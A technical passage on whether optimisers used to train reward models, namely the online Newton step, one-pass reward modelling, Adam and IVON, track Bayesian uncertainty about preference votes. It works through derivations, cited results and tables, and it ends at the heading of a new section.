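Online learning proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ the learner commits to parameters $\theta_{t-1}$, then sees a loss function $\ell_t$ and pays $\ell_t(\theta_{t-1})$. The losses can come from anywhere, and an adversary may even choose them. Under those terms no learner can guarantee a low total loss, so theorists measure regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameter vector $u$ in hindsight:

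$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_{t-1}) - \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

Suppose annotators favour answer A 500 times, then favour answer B 500 times. The best fixed reward gap for the whole sequence is zero, so a learner has low regret if it predicts about as well as giving even odds every time.

The online Newton step, which Elad Hazan and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps a matrix $\Lambda_t$ alongside the parameters:

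$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + \eta c \, \nabla \ell_t \nabla \ell_t^{\top}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \Lambda_t^{-1} \nabla \ell_t$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $c$ a small constant. The outer product $\nabla \ell_t \nabla \ell_t^{\top}$ acts only along the gradient, so the matrix grows in directions where the learner has met steep losses, and later steps in those directions become shorter. If a step leaves the allowed region, the algorithm moves the parameters back to the nearest allowed point, using $\Lambda_t$ to measure distance. Newton's classical method divides the gradient by the curvature at the current point alone. Lattimore (2024) points out in *Bandit Convex Optimisation* that the online version instead uses the curvature accumulated over all rounds.

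### The Gaussian behind the algorithm

Van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, derive this update from a rule for distributions. Under exponential weights, the learner keeps a probability distribution over parameters and rescales it after each round:

$$P_t(\theta) \propto P_{t-1}(\theta)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(\theta)}$$

If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and $\eta = 1$, the exponential factor is the likelihood and the update is Bayes' rule. Exponential weights generalises Bayes' rule by allowing losses that don't come from a probability model and by letting $\eta$ make each observation count as more or less than one. With $\eta = 0.1$, 100 identical votes narrow the distribution only as much as ten would with $\eta = 1$.

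The exact distribution is usually hard to compute, so van der Hoeven and colleagues replace each loss with a simpler surrogate, and the learner uses the mean of the resulting distribution. The simplest surrogate is the tangent to the loss at the current parameters. Multiplying a Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 I$ by $e^{-\eta \nabla \ell_t^{\top} \theta}$ shifts its mean by $-\eta \sigma^2 \nabla \ell_t$ without changing its covariance. The mean therefore follows ordinary online gradient descent with step size $\eta \sigma^2$, and the covariance remains $\sigma^2 I$ however much data arrives.

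Adding a curved term to the tangent gives the surrogate

$$\tilde{\ell}_t(\theta) = \nabla \ell_t^{\top}(\theta - \theta_{t-1}) + \frac{c}{2}\big(\nabla \ell_t^{\top}(\theta - \theta_{t-1})\big)^2$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is also quadratic, so the two curvatures add and the precision grows by $\eta c \nabla \ell_t \nabla \ell_t^{\top}$. Completing the square gives the new mean, $\theta_{t-1} - \eta \Lambda_t^{-1} \nabla \ell_t$. This is the online Newton step, with $\theta_t$ as the mean of the distribution and $\Lambda_t$ as its precision.

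| What stands in for the loss | Algorithm for the mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Its tangent | Gradient descent | Never changes |
| Tangent plus equal curvature in every direction | Gradient descent with a step size that falls roughly as $1/t$ | Grows equally in every direction, whatever the data |
| Tangent plus curvature along the gradient | Online Newton step | Grows in the directions of past gradients |
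| Nothing (the log-loss itself, $\eta = 1$) | Mean of the exact posterior | That of the exact posterior |

So a proof that some optimiser "is Bayesian" is little evidence by itself that it tracks uncertainty. Such a proof exists for plain gradient descent, even though its covariance is the same after 100,000 votes as after none.

### Low regret does not fix the width

With $k$ parameters, gradients no longer than $G$ and comparison vectors no longer than $D$, van der Hoeven and colleagues bound the regret of the online Newton step by

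$$\frac{k}{2c} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\eta \sigma^2 c\, G^2 T}{k}\right) + \frac{D^2}{2 \eta \sigma^2}$$

For a single reward gap between −3 and 3, with $\eta\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound is about 31 after 100 votes and 133 after 10,000, or 0.31 and 0.013 per vote. By comparison, always predicting even odds loses 0.69 per vote. The bound holds for every sequence of votes, including ones that no Bradley-Terry model would produce.

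The algorithm's predictions and its bound don't determine the covariance. Van der Hoeven and colleagues note that $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ affect both only through their product. Multiplying $\eta$ by 100 and dividing $\sigma^2$ by 100 therefore leaves the predictions and the bound unchanged but makes the covariance 100 times smaller. Only the Bayesian reading, with $\eta = 1$ and a prior that someone believes, fixes the covariance's scale.

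Even at $\eta = 1$, the constant $c$ distorts the width. The proof needs the surrogate to lie below the true loss throughout the allowed region, so $c$ must be small enough to work where the ratio of the loss's curvature to its squared slope is lowest. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this ratio can be as low as $e^{-R}$ when reward gaps range up to $R$. With gaps between −3 and 3, the formula gives $c \approx 0.021$. The alternating votes of the earlier example would then raise the precision from 1 to about 1.6, compared with about 26 for the Kalman filter. This error is on the cautious side, since it overstates the uncertainty.

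Lattimore's setting is another case where the guarantee holds but the precision does not match the posterior's. The learner sees only noisy loss values and must estimate gradients from them, so the analysis uses a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ to control the noise. If the loss has constant curvature $h$ and the precision starts at 1, a learning rate of exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$ brings the precision to $1 + 100h$ after $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, whereas full-weight updating would bring it to $1 + 10{,}000h$.

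The online Newton matrix and the filter differ in the kind of curvature they add up, as well as its scale. The online Newton matrix adds up squared gradients for the votes that occurred, which match the filter's Fisher terms on average only if the predictions are right. If the model gives A a 90% chance but people are evenly split, the squared gradient averages 0.41 per vote and the Fisher term is 0.09. After adjusting for scale, the online Newton matrix therefore grows more than four times as fast as the filter's Fisher sum. If everyone votes for A, it grows by only 0.01 per vote on the same scale. A badly mistaken model would therefore accumulate precision faster than an accurate one.

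### One-pass reward modelling

*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this family of methods to preference data. Developers who keep collecting comparisons normally refit the reward model to the whole dataset at each round. At round $t$, the time this takes grows as $t \log t$ and the storage it needs grows as $t$. The one-pass method uses each comparison once, discards it, and takes the same time at every round.

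The theory treats the reward as linear in fixed features from a pretrained language model. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, $p$ the predicted vote probability at parameters $\theta$, and $F_t(\theta) = p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}$ the resulting Fisher term. Leaving out the projection back into the allowed region, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \big(H_{t-1} + \eta F_t(\theta_{t-1})\big)^{-1} \nabla \ell_t, \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} + F_t(\theta_t)$$

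with $H_0 = \lambda I$. Because it accumulates Fisher terms instead of squared gradients, this method is closer to the Kalman filter than the textbook online Newton step is. At $\eta = 1$ the first equation is exactly the filter's step. The theory sets $\eta$ above 1.3, which gives the newest comparison more weight in the step than each earlier one.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter $\theta^*$ satisfies

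$$(\theta^* - \theta_t)^{\top} H_t\, (\theta^* - \theta_t) \leq \rho_t^2$$

at every round, where $\rho_t$ is of order $\sqrt{k}\,(\log(t/\delta))^2$. This region is a confidence ellipsoid. It has the same shape as the contours of a Gaussian with precision $H_t$, but the probability attached to it describes the procedure: whatever the true parameter is, at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible vote histories would produce an ellipsoid that misses it. A posterior describes the parameter, given the one history that occurred. The ellipsoid also contains no information about which of its points are more plausible, so one can't average over it to find the chance that people prefer A. (A Gaussian built from the inverse of $H_t$ does appear in the proof, but only as a device for bounding the loss.)

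The ellipsoid is also far larger than a posterior's credible region. With 4,096 features, a Gaussian posterior has 95% of its mass within a radius of about 65 in these units. For 30,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression for $\rho_t$ exceeds 11,000 before any constant factor.

The theorem's value for $\lambda$ is a bigger problem. If feature and parameter vectors have length at most 1, the formula in the proof gives $\lambda \approx 1.1$ million for 4,096 features. One comparison adds at most 1 to the precision in any direction, so 30,000 comparisons would raise it by less than 3%. With the theorem's constants, the precision would therefore be nearly the same for a question people had answered as for one they hadn't.

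For choosing what to ask, though, the overall scale doesn't matter. The method selects the prompt and pair of answers with the largest

$$\sqrt{z^{\top} H_t^{-1} z}$$

which is the standard deviation of the reward gap under the corresponding Gaussian. If each question has its own direction and the precision starts at 1, a question that nobody has answered scores 1 and one with 100 evenly split votes scores about 0.2. The rule therefore avoids the trap of returning forever to permanent disagreements. One with 100 unanimous votes would score about 0.3, because a vote that the model confidently predicts adds little Fisher information. That ordering makes sense for someone who wants the exact size of the reward gap, and less for someone who only needs to know which answer people prefer.

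### What the version for Llama-3-8B leaves out

The experiments trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open-weight language models. Li and colleagues considered the full matrix too costly at this scale, so they replaced both the part that accumulates curvature and the part that uses it to choose queries. (For the 4,096 features they report, the matrix would take about 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so a version that trained only the final linear layer could have kept it.)

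The practical version replaces $H_t$ with the curvature of the current loss plus a multiple of the identity matrix that grows on a preset schedule. The growing term is meant to stand in for past curvature, but it grows equally in every direction and doesn't depend on which comparisons people made. For a single comparison with fixed features, the step points in the same direction as the plain gradient and differs only in length, because $\nabla \ell_t$ and the curvature both lie along $z$.

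The practical query rule samples several answers to a prompt and uses only the reward estimate to pick the highest and lowest. If two answers differ only in a direction that no comparison has covered, their predicted reward gap is zero, so the practical rule would rank that pair last, whereas the theoretical rule would rank it first.

With 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the results were:

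| Training method | Choice of comparisons | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 69.51% | 4,876 s | 67.36% | 4,653 s |
| Standard | Active | 69.82% | 4,982 s | 67.25% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass | Random | 68.97% | 1,456 s | 66.80% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass | Active | 70.43% | 1,489 s | 67.11% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast at similar accuracy. Active selection improved its results by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen, where the reported margins are about half a point. In a separate test with 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, it also reached a lower loss sooner than standard training. These are good results for an optimiser that uses little compute, but they don't show whether a reward model tracks uncertainty, because the tested version left out the matrix that could have tracked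 it.

### Predicting with the whole posterior

Every method so far predicts with one parameter vector, even when it also stores a matrix. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, study a learner that averages its predictions over the posterior instead:

$$\hat{p}_t = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_{t-1}}\big[\sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t)\big]$$

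This is exponential weights on the log-loss with $\eta = 1$ and a Gaussian prior, which makes it exact Bayesian prediction. The width of the posterior now affects what the learner predicts. Take the earlier case of a reward gap with prior variance 100 and a single vote for A. The exact posterior mean is 7.9, and a learner that used only this number would give A a 99.96% chance of winning the next vote. Averaging over the posterior gives 92%. If the next vote goes to B, the first learner's loss is 7.9 and the second's about 2.5. (Averaging makes no difference where the posterior is symmetric around zero, since both learners then predict one half at any width.)

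The difference in worst-case regret is large. Let $B$ be the greatest length of the parameter vectors in the comparison. Ignoring constant factors, the known bound is $B\sqrt{T}$ for gradient descent and $k e^{B} \log T$ for the online Newton step, where the exponential comes from the tiny $c$ that large reward gaps require. For the averaged predictor it is $k \log(BT)$. With $B = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$ votes, the three bounds are 1,000, about $200{,}000k$ and about $12k$. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound showing that any learner that predicts with one allowed parameter vector, however it chooses that vector, can have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ once $B$ grows as fast as $\log T$.

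Averaging also works when a linear model can fit the data perfectly, in which case the best-fitting parameters grow without bound. As the prior becomes very wide, the averaged probability of A approaches the share of directions that favour A, among all directions in parameter space that agree with every past label. Perfect fits are easy to get in reward modelling. With 4,096 features in general position, a linear model could almost certainly fit even random votes on 6,400 comparisons.

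Reaching this regret takes a lot of computation. Di Gennaro and colleagues reduce the worst-case running time from order $B^{18}T^{37}$ to $B^3T^5$, and in practice using a constant number of sampling chains per round reduces it to order $T^2$. On three standard classification datasets, with 2,000 examples each, the averaged predictor had a lower loss than both gradient descent and the online Newton step. It only slightly outperformed AIOLI, a faster method that uses a quadratic surrogate and no posterior sampling, and AIOLI did better when $B$ was very small.

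## Does Adam keep a record of uncertainty?

Developers usually tune language models with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, or its variant AdamW, and rarely with the methods described so far. Kingma and Ba described Adam's running average of squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that they gave no evidence for this. If Kingma and Ba were right, every model preference-tuned with either optimizer would finish training with a rough estimate of each weight's precision, without extra computation.

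### Two running averages

For a single weight with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}$$

The first average smooths the gradient and the second smooths its square. The hats mark the averages after Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, because both start at zero and would otherwise be too small early on. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so.

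A Bayesian derivation gives a similar formula without the square root. Take the Kalman filter with fading memory, apply it to one weight, and write $s$ for the weight's variance. At each step the filter keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its precision and adds the new squared gradient:

$$\frac{1}{s_t} = \frac{1-\lambda}{s_{t-1}} + g_t^2$$

The precision settles when the amount forgotten, $\lambda/s$, equals the average amount gained, $\langle g^2 \rangle$, so the variance settles at $\lambda/\langle g^2 \rangle$. The filter multiplies the gradient by this variance, so it divides by the mean square, whereas Adam divides by the root mean square. If one weight's gradients are 100 times larger than another's, the filter's steps for that weight are 100 times smaller, while Adam's steps are the same size for both.

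The units don't match either. A variance has the units of the weight squared and the gradient of a log-likelihood has the inverse units of the weight, so their product has the units of the weight, as a step must. Adam's ratio $\hat{m}/\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ has no units, so $\eta$ must have the units of the weight. Anyone who gives a Bayesian account of the square root has to explain where a step size with those units comes from.

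### Aitchison's drifting target

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, finds it in the training process. Suppose two weights both raise the reward for long answers. If training increases one of them, the best value of the other falls. Since the optimiser adjusts all weights at once, the best value of each weight, given the others, keeps moving. A filter with a full covariance matrix could calculate these movements. A filter that stores one variance per weight can't, so Aitchison treats them as random drift with standard deviation $\eta$ per step, plus a weak pull towards zero that keeps the drift within a prior variance $\sigma^2$:

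$$s_t^{-} = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)^2 s_{t-1} + \eta^2, \qquad \frac{1}{s_t} = \frac{1}{s_t^{-}} + g_t^2$$

Here $s_t^{-}$ is the variance just before the new gradient arrives. If we ignore the pull, drift adds $\eta^2$ to the variance at each step, and the gradient removes about $s^2 \langle g^2 \rangle$. The two balance at $s = \eta/\sqrt{\langle g^2 \rangle}$, which is the factor by which Adam multiplies its smoothed gradient. In the fading-memory filter, forgetting adds about $\lambda s$, so the balance is at $s = \lambda/\langle g^2 \rangle$. The square root therefore appears because drift adds a fixed amount of variance rather than a fixed proportion. Ollivier's theorem does not cover this kind of drift.

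With the pull included, the balance becomes

$$\frac{1}{s} \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\sigma^4 \langle g^2 \rangle}{\eta^2}}\right)$$

Aitchison sets both $\sigma^2$ and $\eta$ to about 0.001, which gives these values:

| Root-mean-square gradient | Adam's multiplier | Variance $s$ | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |
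| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00062 | Something in between |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | Adam |

When a weight's gradients are small, its variance stays near the prior value, so all such weights share one step size, as in SGD. When the gradients are large, the variance follows Adam's multiplier. Aitchison calls the resulting optimiser AdaBayes. Its pull towards zero acts directly on the weight rather than through the gradient, which reproduces the weight decay that distinguishes AdamW from Adam. The printed pseudocode for the fixed-point version of AdaBayes has $1/s$ where it should have $s$.

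AdaBayes also works as an optimiser. With a 34-layer image network on CIFAR-10, its test error was 4.84%, compared with 5.08% for AdamW, 5.17% for SGD and 7.11% for Adam. On the harder CIFAR-100, SGD had a slightly lower error than AdaBayes, 22.71% compared with 22.92%. These experiments measured error and loss, and did not test whether weights with larger variances were further from their best values.

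### A hundred times more data

Aitchison's derivation is favourable to the view that Adam tracks a posterior, because in it $\eta/\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ is an approximate posterior variance. But the derivation treats the quantity being estimated as a moving target. Old gradients reflect where the target used to be, so the variance settles at a fixed level however long training continues.

If the gradients in the last row of the table stayed the same size and the target didn't move, the precision would start at 1,000 and gain 100 per step, so the variance would be about 0.00001 after 1,000 steps and 0.0000001 after 100,000. With the same gradients, the AdaBayes variance is 0.000095 at both points. Aitchison describes the two ends of the table as the low-data and high-data limits, but "data" there means the Fisher information in each step, so a longer run doesn't move a weight from one limit to the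 other.

Adam's own average fails in the same way on the votes from the opening example. If the reward gap has its own weight and evenly split votes arrive one per step while the predicted probability stays near one half, every squared gradient is about 0.25. $\hat{v}$ is therefore about 0.25 after both 100 votes and 10,000. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance falls from about 0.038 to 0.0004 over the same period, a factor of 96. The uncorrected average $v$ grows at first, reaching 0.024 after 100 votes, but dividing by $1-\beta_2^t$ removes this dependence on the number of votes.

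The average $\hat{v}$ contains some information about the amount of evidence. If each question has its own weight, $\hat{v}$ is about 0.025 for a question that receives 10% of the votes, 0.00025 for one that receives 0.1%, and zero for one that nobody answers. An even split can therefore be distinguished from no votes. But $\hat{v}$ reflects a question's *share* of recent votes, so a tenth of 1,000 comparisons gives the same value as a tenth of 100,000, although the first is 100 votes and the second is 10,000.

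Even as a record of shares, it has two defects. First, the square root compresses differences. If one question has 100 times as many votes as another, its posterior variance should be about 100 times smaller, but Adam's multiplier is only 10 times smaller. Second, the average gives old comparisons less and less weight, as the fading-memory filter does, so 10,000 unrelated comparisons shrink a question's $v$ by a factor of about 22,000.

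Reducing $\eta$ towards the end of training doesn't repair this, since, as with plain gradient descent, the reduction is the same for every weight.

### The spread of the gradients

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) gives a more literal account of what the two averages estimate. Orvieto and Gower trained over 1,300 language models to find out which parts of Adam matter. In the main comparison, with 160 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens of text, Adam reached a perplexity of 21.86 (lower means better prediction), while plain SGD reached 53.62. Signum, which uses only the sign of the smoothed gradient, reached 23.23, so most of Adam's advantage over SGD doesn't depend on $v$. The remaining gap still matters in practice, since Adam matched Signum's final result with three quarters of the training budget.

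They also found that setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ works nearly as well as tuning the two separately. In their tests across batch sizes it never cost more than 0.3 points of perplexity. This is close to what language-model developers do already, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ a common choice. (At 0.95, $v$ has a memory of only about 20 steps.)

With equal betas, and ignoring $\epsilon$ and the corrections for starting at zero, the step has a simple form. Write $\tau^2$ for a running estimate of the gradient's variance around its mean $m$. Then $v = m^2 + \tau^2$, and Adam moves the weight by

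$$-\eta\, \frac{\text{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2/m^2}}$$

The weight moves by nearly the full $\eta$ if successive gradients agree, and by about a third of that if their standard deviation is three times their mean. Orvieto and Gower prove that $m$ and $\tau^2$ are the mean and variance of the Gaussian that, at each step, best balances making the latest gradient likely with staying close to the previous Gaussian. Adam thus performs a form of approximate Bayesian inference, but it infers only the mean and variance of the gradient.

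This is the difference between a standard deviation and a standard error. Measuring the heights of 10,000 people instead of 100 gives about the same standard deviation, because people's heights vary just as much, but the standard error of the average height falls tenfold. Adam's $\tau^2$ corresponds to the standard deviation. It measures how much the votes conflict, and is about 0.25 when they are evenly split. The posterior variance corresponds to the standard error, since it measures uncertainty about the reward gap.

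Orvieto and Gower acknowledge that their theorem does not explain why Adam divides one estimate by the square root of the other. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) propose a reason in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, where they treat training as navigation with only noisy information about the local slope and curvature of the loss. In their framework, planning one step ahead gives gradient descent or Newton's method, while planning far ahead, with momentum and little friction, gives division by the square root of the estimated curvature.

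Adam's update rule can therefore be derived from beliefs about a weight's drifting best value, the distribution of its gradients, or the shape of the loss nearby. These derivations explain Adam's square root differently, but none requires the learner's uncertainty about people's preferences to shrink as it sees more comparisons.

### Other gaps between the average and a precision

Multiplying $v$ by the number of comparisons would restore the missing count, but the result would still differ from the Fisher information. Training code averages the gradients in a batch before Adam squares them, while the Fisher information adds up the squares of individual gradients. If a batch contains 64 evenly split votes on one question, the gradients of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and the batch adds nothing to $v$, although its Fisher information is $64 \times 0.25 = 16$.

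Random imbalances in other batches make up for this on average, if the model's predictions are right. With 6,400 evenly split votes in random batches of 64, $\hat{v}$ averages about 0.0039. Multiplying this by the number of votes and the batch size gives 1,600, the correct total. Adam's state includes a step counter from which one could work out the number of votes, but repeated passes through the data would inflate that number.

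If the model's predictions are wrong, squared gradients from real votes are a poor estimate of the Fisher information, as they are in the online Newton matrix, and batching makes the error larger. In the earlier example, where the model gives A a 90% chance but people are evenly split, the square of the summed gradient over 64 votes averages about 670, while the Fisher information for those votes is 5.8.

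Computing squared gradients from real votes also makes agreement look like a lack of data. Once the model gives A a 99% chance, each further vote for A adds a squared gradient of only 0.0001, about a hundredth of the Fisher information at that prediction.

Finally, $v$ has no entries for pairs of weights, so it handles comparisons as poorly as LoKO's diagonal covariance does.

### What the average is still good for

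These gaps matter less when a method needs only the relative sizes of the entries. Li, Dangel and colleagues replaced the Fisher diagonal in earlier methods with $v$ from the end of training, and called this substitute the "Squisher". The table shows accuracy or benchmark scores in four of their six settings. The baselines are plain averaging for merging, random choice for pruning and for keeping weights, and ordinary training for the last row.

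| Use | Fisher diagonal | Adam's average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight fine-tuned language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Pruning 75% of an image network | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The average works about as well as the Fisher diagonal and takes almost no time to obtain. Computing the Fisher diagonals for the merging experiment took about eight hours, while loading the stored averages took less than a tenth of a second. But the average's lead in merging is not robust. The Fisher diagonal scored higher, 59.0 to 55.1, when Li, Dangel and colleagues merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last.

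The last row is the most informative about uncertainty. It uses elastic weight consolidation, which penalises each weight for moving away from its old value in proportion to its Fisher information. This treats the posterior from the old task as a Gaussian prior for the new one, so the entries must match the precisions of that prior in size as well as order. Multiplying Adam's average by the number of examples gave an accuracy of 75.30. Without that factor, accuracy fell to 61.53, no better than with no penalty. Li, Dangel and colleagues found the factor by experiment and give no formal derivation. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95, the common choice for language models, reduced the rescaled result to 72.80.

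Adam's average of squared gradients is therefore useful for ranking weights by how strongly they affect the loss, but it can be used as a precision only after it is scaled by the amount of data.

### The Bayesian learning rule

A different approach is to build the data count into the optimiser. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, start from an objective over a distribution $q$ instead of a single set of weights:

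$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term favours weights that fit the $N$ examples, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior $p$. If the losses are negative log-likelihoods and $q$ can be any distribution, the solution is the exact posterior. Their rule restricts $q$ to a convenient family and follows the natural gradient of this objective. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and precision $S$ it gives

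$$S_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\, S_t + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}\big], \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \rho\, S_{t+1}^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed loss plus the prior's contribution, and $\rho$ is a learning rate.

The precision here is a running average, like Adam's $v$, but it averages the curvature of the *whole dataset's* loss. In the vote example, it settles near 26 for 100 votes and near 2,501 for 10,000, which are the posterior precisions. Holding $S$ fixed turns the rule into gradient descent, just as using the tangent surrogate turned exponential weights into gradient descent.

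Khan and Rue list RMSprop among the algorithms their rule can produce with further approximations. RMSprop is Adam's predecessor and divides by the same square root, but has no momentum. The square root is one of the approximations needed to get RMSprop from the rule. Aitchison notes that earlier work by Khan and colleagues had to add it as a separate modification to make the update resemble RMSprop.

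### IVON

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, turn this theory into an optimiser with nearly the same running cost as Adam. Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) stores a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute the batch gradient $\hat{g}$ at $\theta$ instead of at the mean.
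3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,(\theta - \mu)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update running averages of the gradient and the curvature, and divide the first by the second, without a square root, to move the mean.
5. Set the variance to $\sigma^2 = 1/\big(\lambda (h + \delta)\big)$, where $h$ is the averaged curvature and $\delta$ the weight decay.

The third step works because the gradient changes in proportion to the curvature. Near the mean, the gradient at $\theta$ is roughly the gradient at $\mu$ plus the curvature times $\theta - \mu$. Multiplying by $(\theta - \mu)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over random draws of $\theta$ cancels the gradient at $\mu$ and leaves the curvature. IVON never squares a gradient, so it avoids the distortions from batch averaging and from real votes.

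The fifth step includes $\lambda$, the number that Adam lacks. Shen and colleagues normally set it to the number of training examples. With 100 evenly split votes, the average curvature is about 0.25. A prior variance of 1 corresponds to $\delta = 1/100$, so the variance is $1/(100 \times 0.26)$, or 0.038. With 10,000 votes and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, it is 0.0004. If only 100 of the 10,000 votes concern this question, the average curvature falls to 0.0025 and the variance returns to 0.038. A question with no votes keeps its prior variance of 1. In this simple case IVON passes the opening test, although it still ignores correlations between weights.

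IVON also performs well at scale. A 773-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch with IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 with AdamW. On ImageNet, IVON raised an image network's accuracy from 75.2% to 77.5% and reduced its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 6.6 percentage points to 2.2. More direct evidence about the posterior comes from a 2021 competition, which an earlier version of IVON won. The competition scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of specialised processors. The winning entry combined several separately trained IVON models.

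### IVON-LoRA, and what calibration can't show

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) applied IVON to LoRA fine-tuning. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight language model, on six sets of commonsense questions, and compared IVON with AdamW and with two other Bayesian methods, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around weights that AdamW has already trained. BLoB learns variances during training, as IVON does, but with a different algorithm. After training, Cong and colleagues also set to zero the 10% of IVON's LoRA weights with the largest variances.

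| Method | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights only | 80.8% | 13.3 |
| IVON-LoRA, average over 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1 |
| Laplace-LoRA, with some correlations | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal | 76.4% | 19.9 |
| BLoB, average over 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4 |

IVON-LoRA is the most accurate and adds less than 1% to the time of a training step, but BLoB and the fuller Laplace method are better calibrated than it is. The two Laplace rows show that dropping correlations more than doubles the calibration error, making it slightly worse than AdamW's.

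IVON-LoRA's calibration advantage over AdamW grows on unfamiliar questions. Cong and colleagues took models tuned on elementary science questions and tested them on college-level science, computing and mathematics. The AdamW model's calibration error rose from 16.3 to 34.2, while IVON-LoRA's rose from 7.6 to 12.0. Both models had about the same accuracy, 42%. A reward model would ideally stay similarly well calibrated on prompts unlike its training comparisons. However, the tests did not include preference data, and their questions had correct answers.

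A developer can't tell from good calibration whether the posterior has the right width, because very different widths can give nearly the same calibration error. In the same college-level test, Cong and colleagues divided the variances by ten before drawing weights, as if they had ten times as much data, and the calibration error went from 12.0 to 11.9. It was 13.1 when they used the mean weights alone, with no variance.

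Developers often don't treat $\lambda$ as a data count. Shen and colleagues make an exception to their rule for fine-tuning on small datasets, and many preference datasets are small. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, use IVON for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, drawing different weights so that the model tries a wider range of solutions. They set $\lambda$ to $10^9$ for one 7-billion-parameter model and $10^{10}$ for another, although the mathematics dataset had about 17,000 problems. Training with their best method collapsed at $10^8$. Settings of $10^9$ and $10^{10}$ make sense for controlling exploration, but if the weight distribution is read as a posterior, even $10^9$ implies nearly 60,000 times as much data as there was.

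### Where the optimiser state goes

Developers seldom release Adam's two averages, although Li, Dangel and colleagues encourage them to. The averages take up twice as much memory as the weights, or 56 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 32-bit precision. For most open-weight models, an outsider who wanted even the rough ranking described above would have to recompute it from data, which developers often don't release either.

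The optimizer's state can also be lost between training stages. Venkatkrishna and colleagues first tuned their models with IVON, making two passes over about 2 million worked examples, then by default reset its curvature estimates to a constant before reinforcement learning. Keeping the learned estimates instead barely changed the results, perhaps because fewer than 8% of the values had moved more than 10% from their starting constant. The supposed posterior was still nearly as wide in one direction as in another. The researchers suggest that a longer first stage might produce a more informative posterior. The variation across weights that IVON learned during reinforcement learning did seem to matter, since replacing it with equal noise on every weight made their best method worse than the standard algorithm.

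A developer who trains with IVON can keep the variances and average each answer over several draws of the weights, which requires running the model several times. Releasing only the means takes less computation. IVON-LoRA still improves accuracy and calibration this way, but the width of the posterior then affects what the model writes only through the choice of which weights to prune.

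## Is the noise in stochastic gradient descent a posterior?

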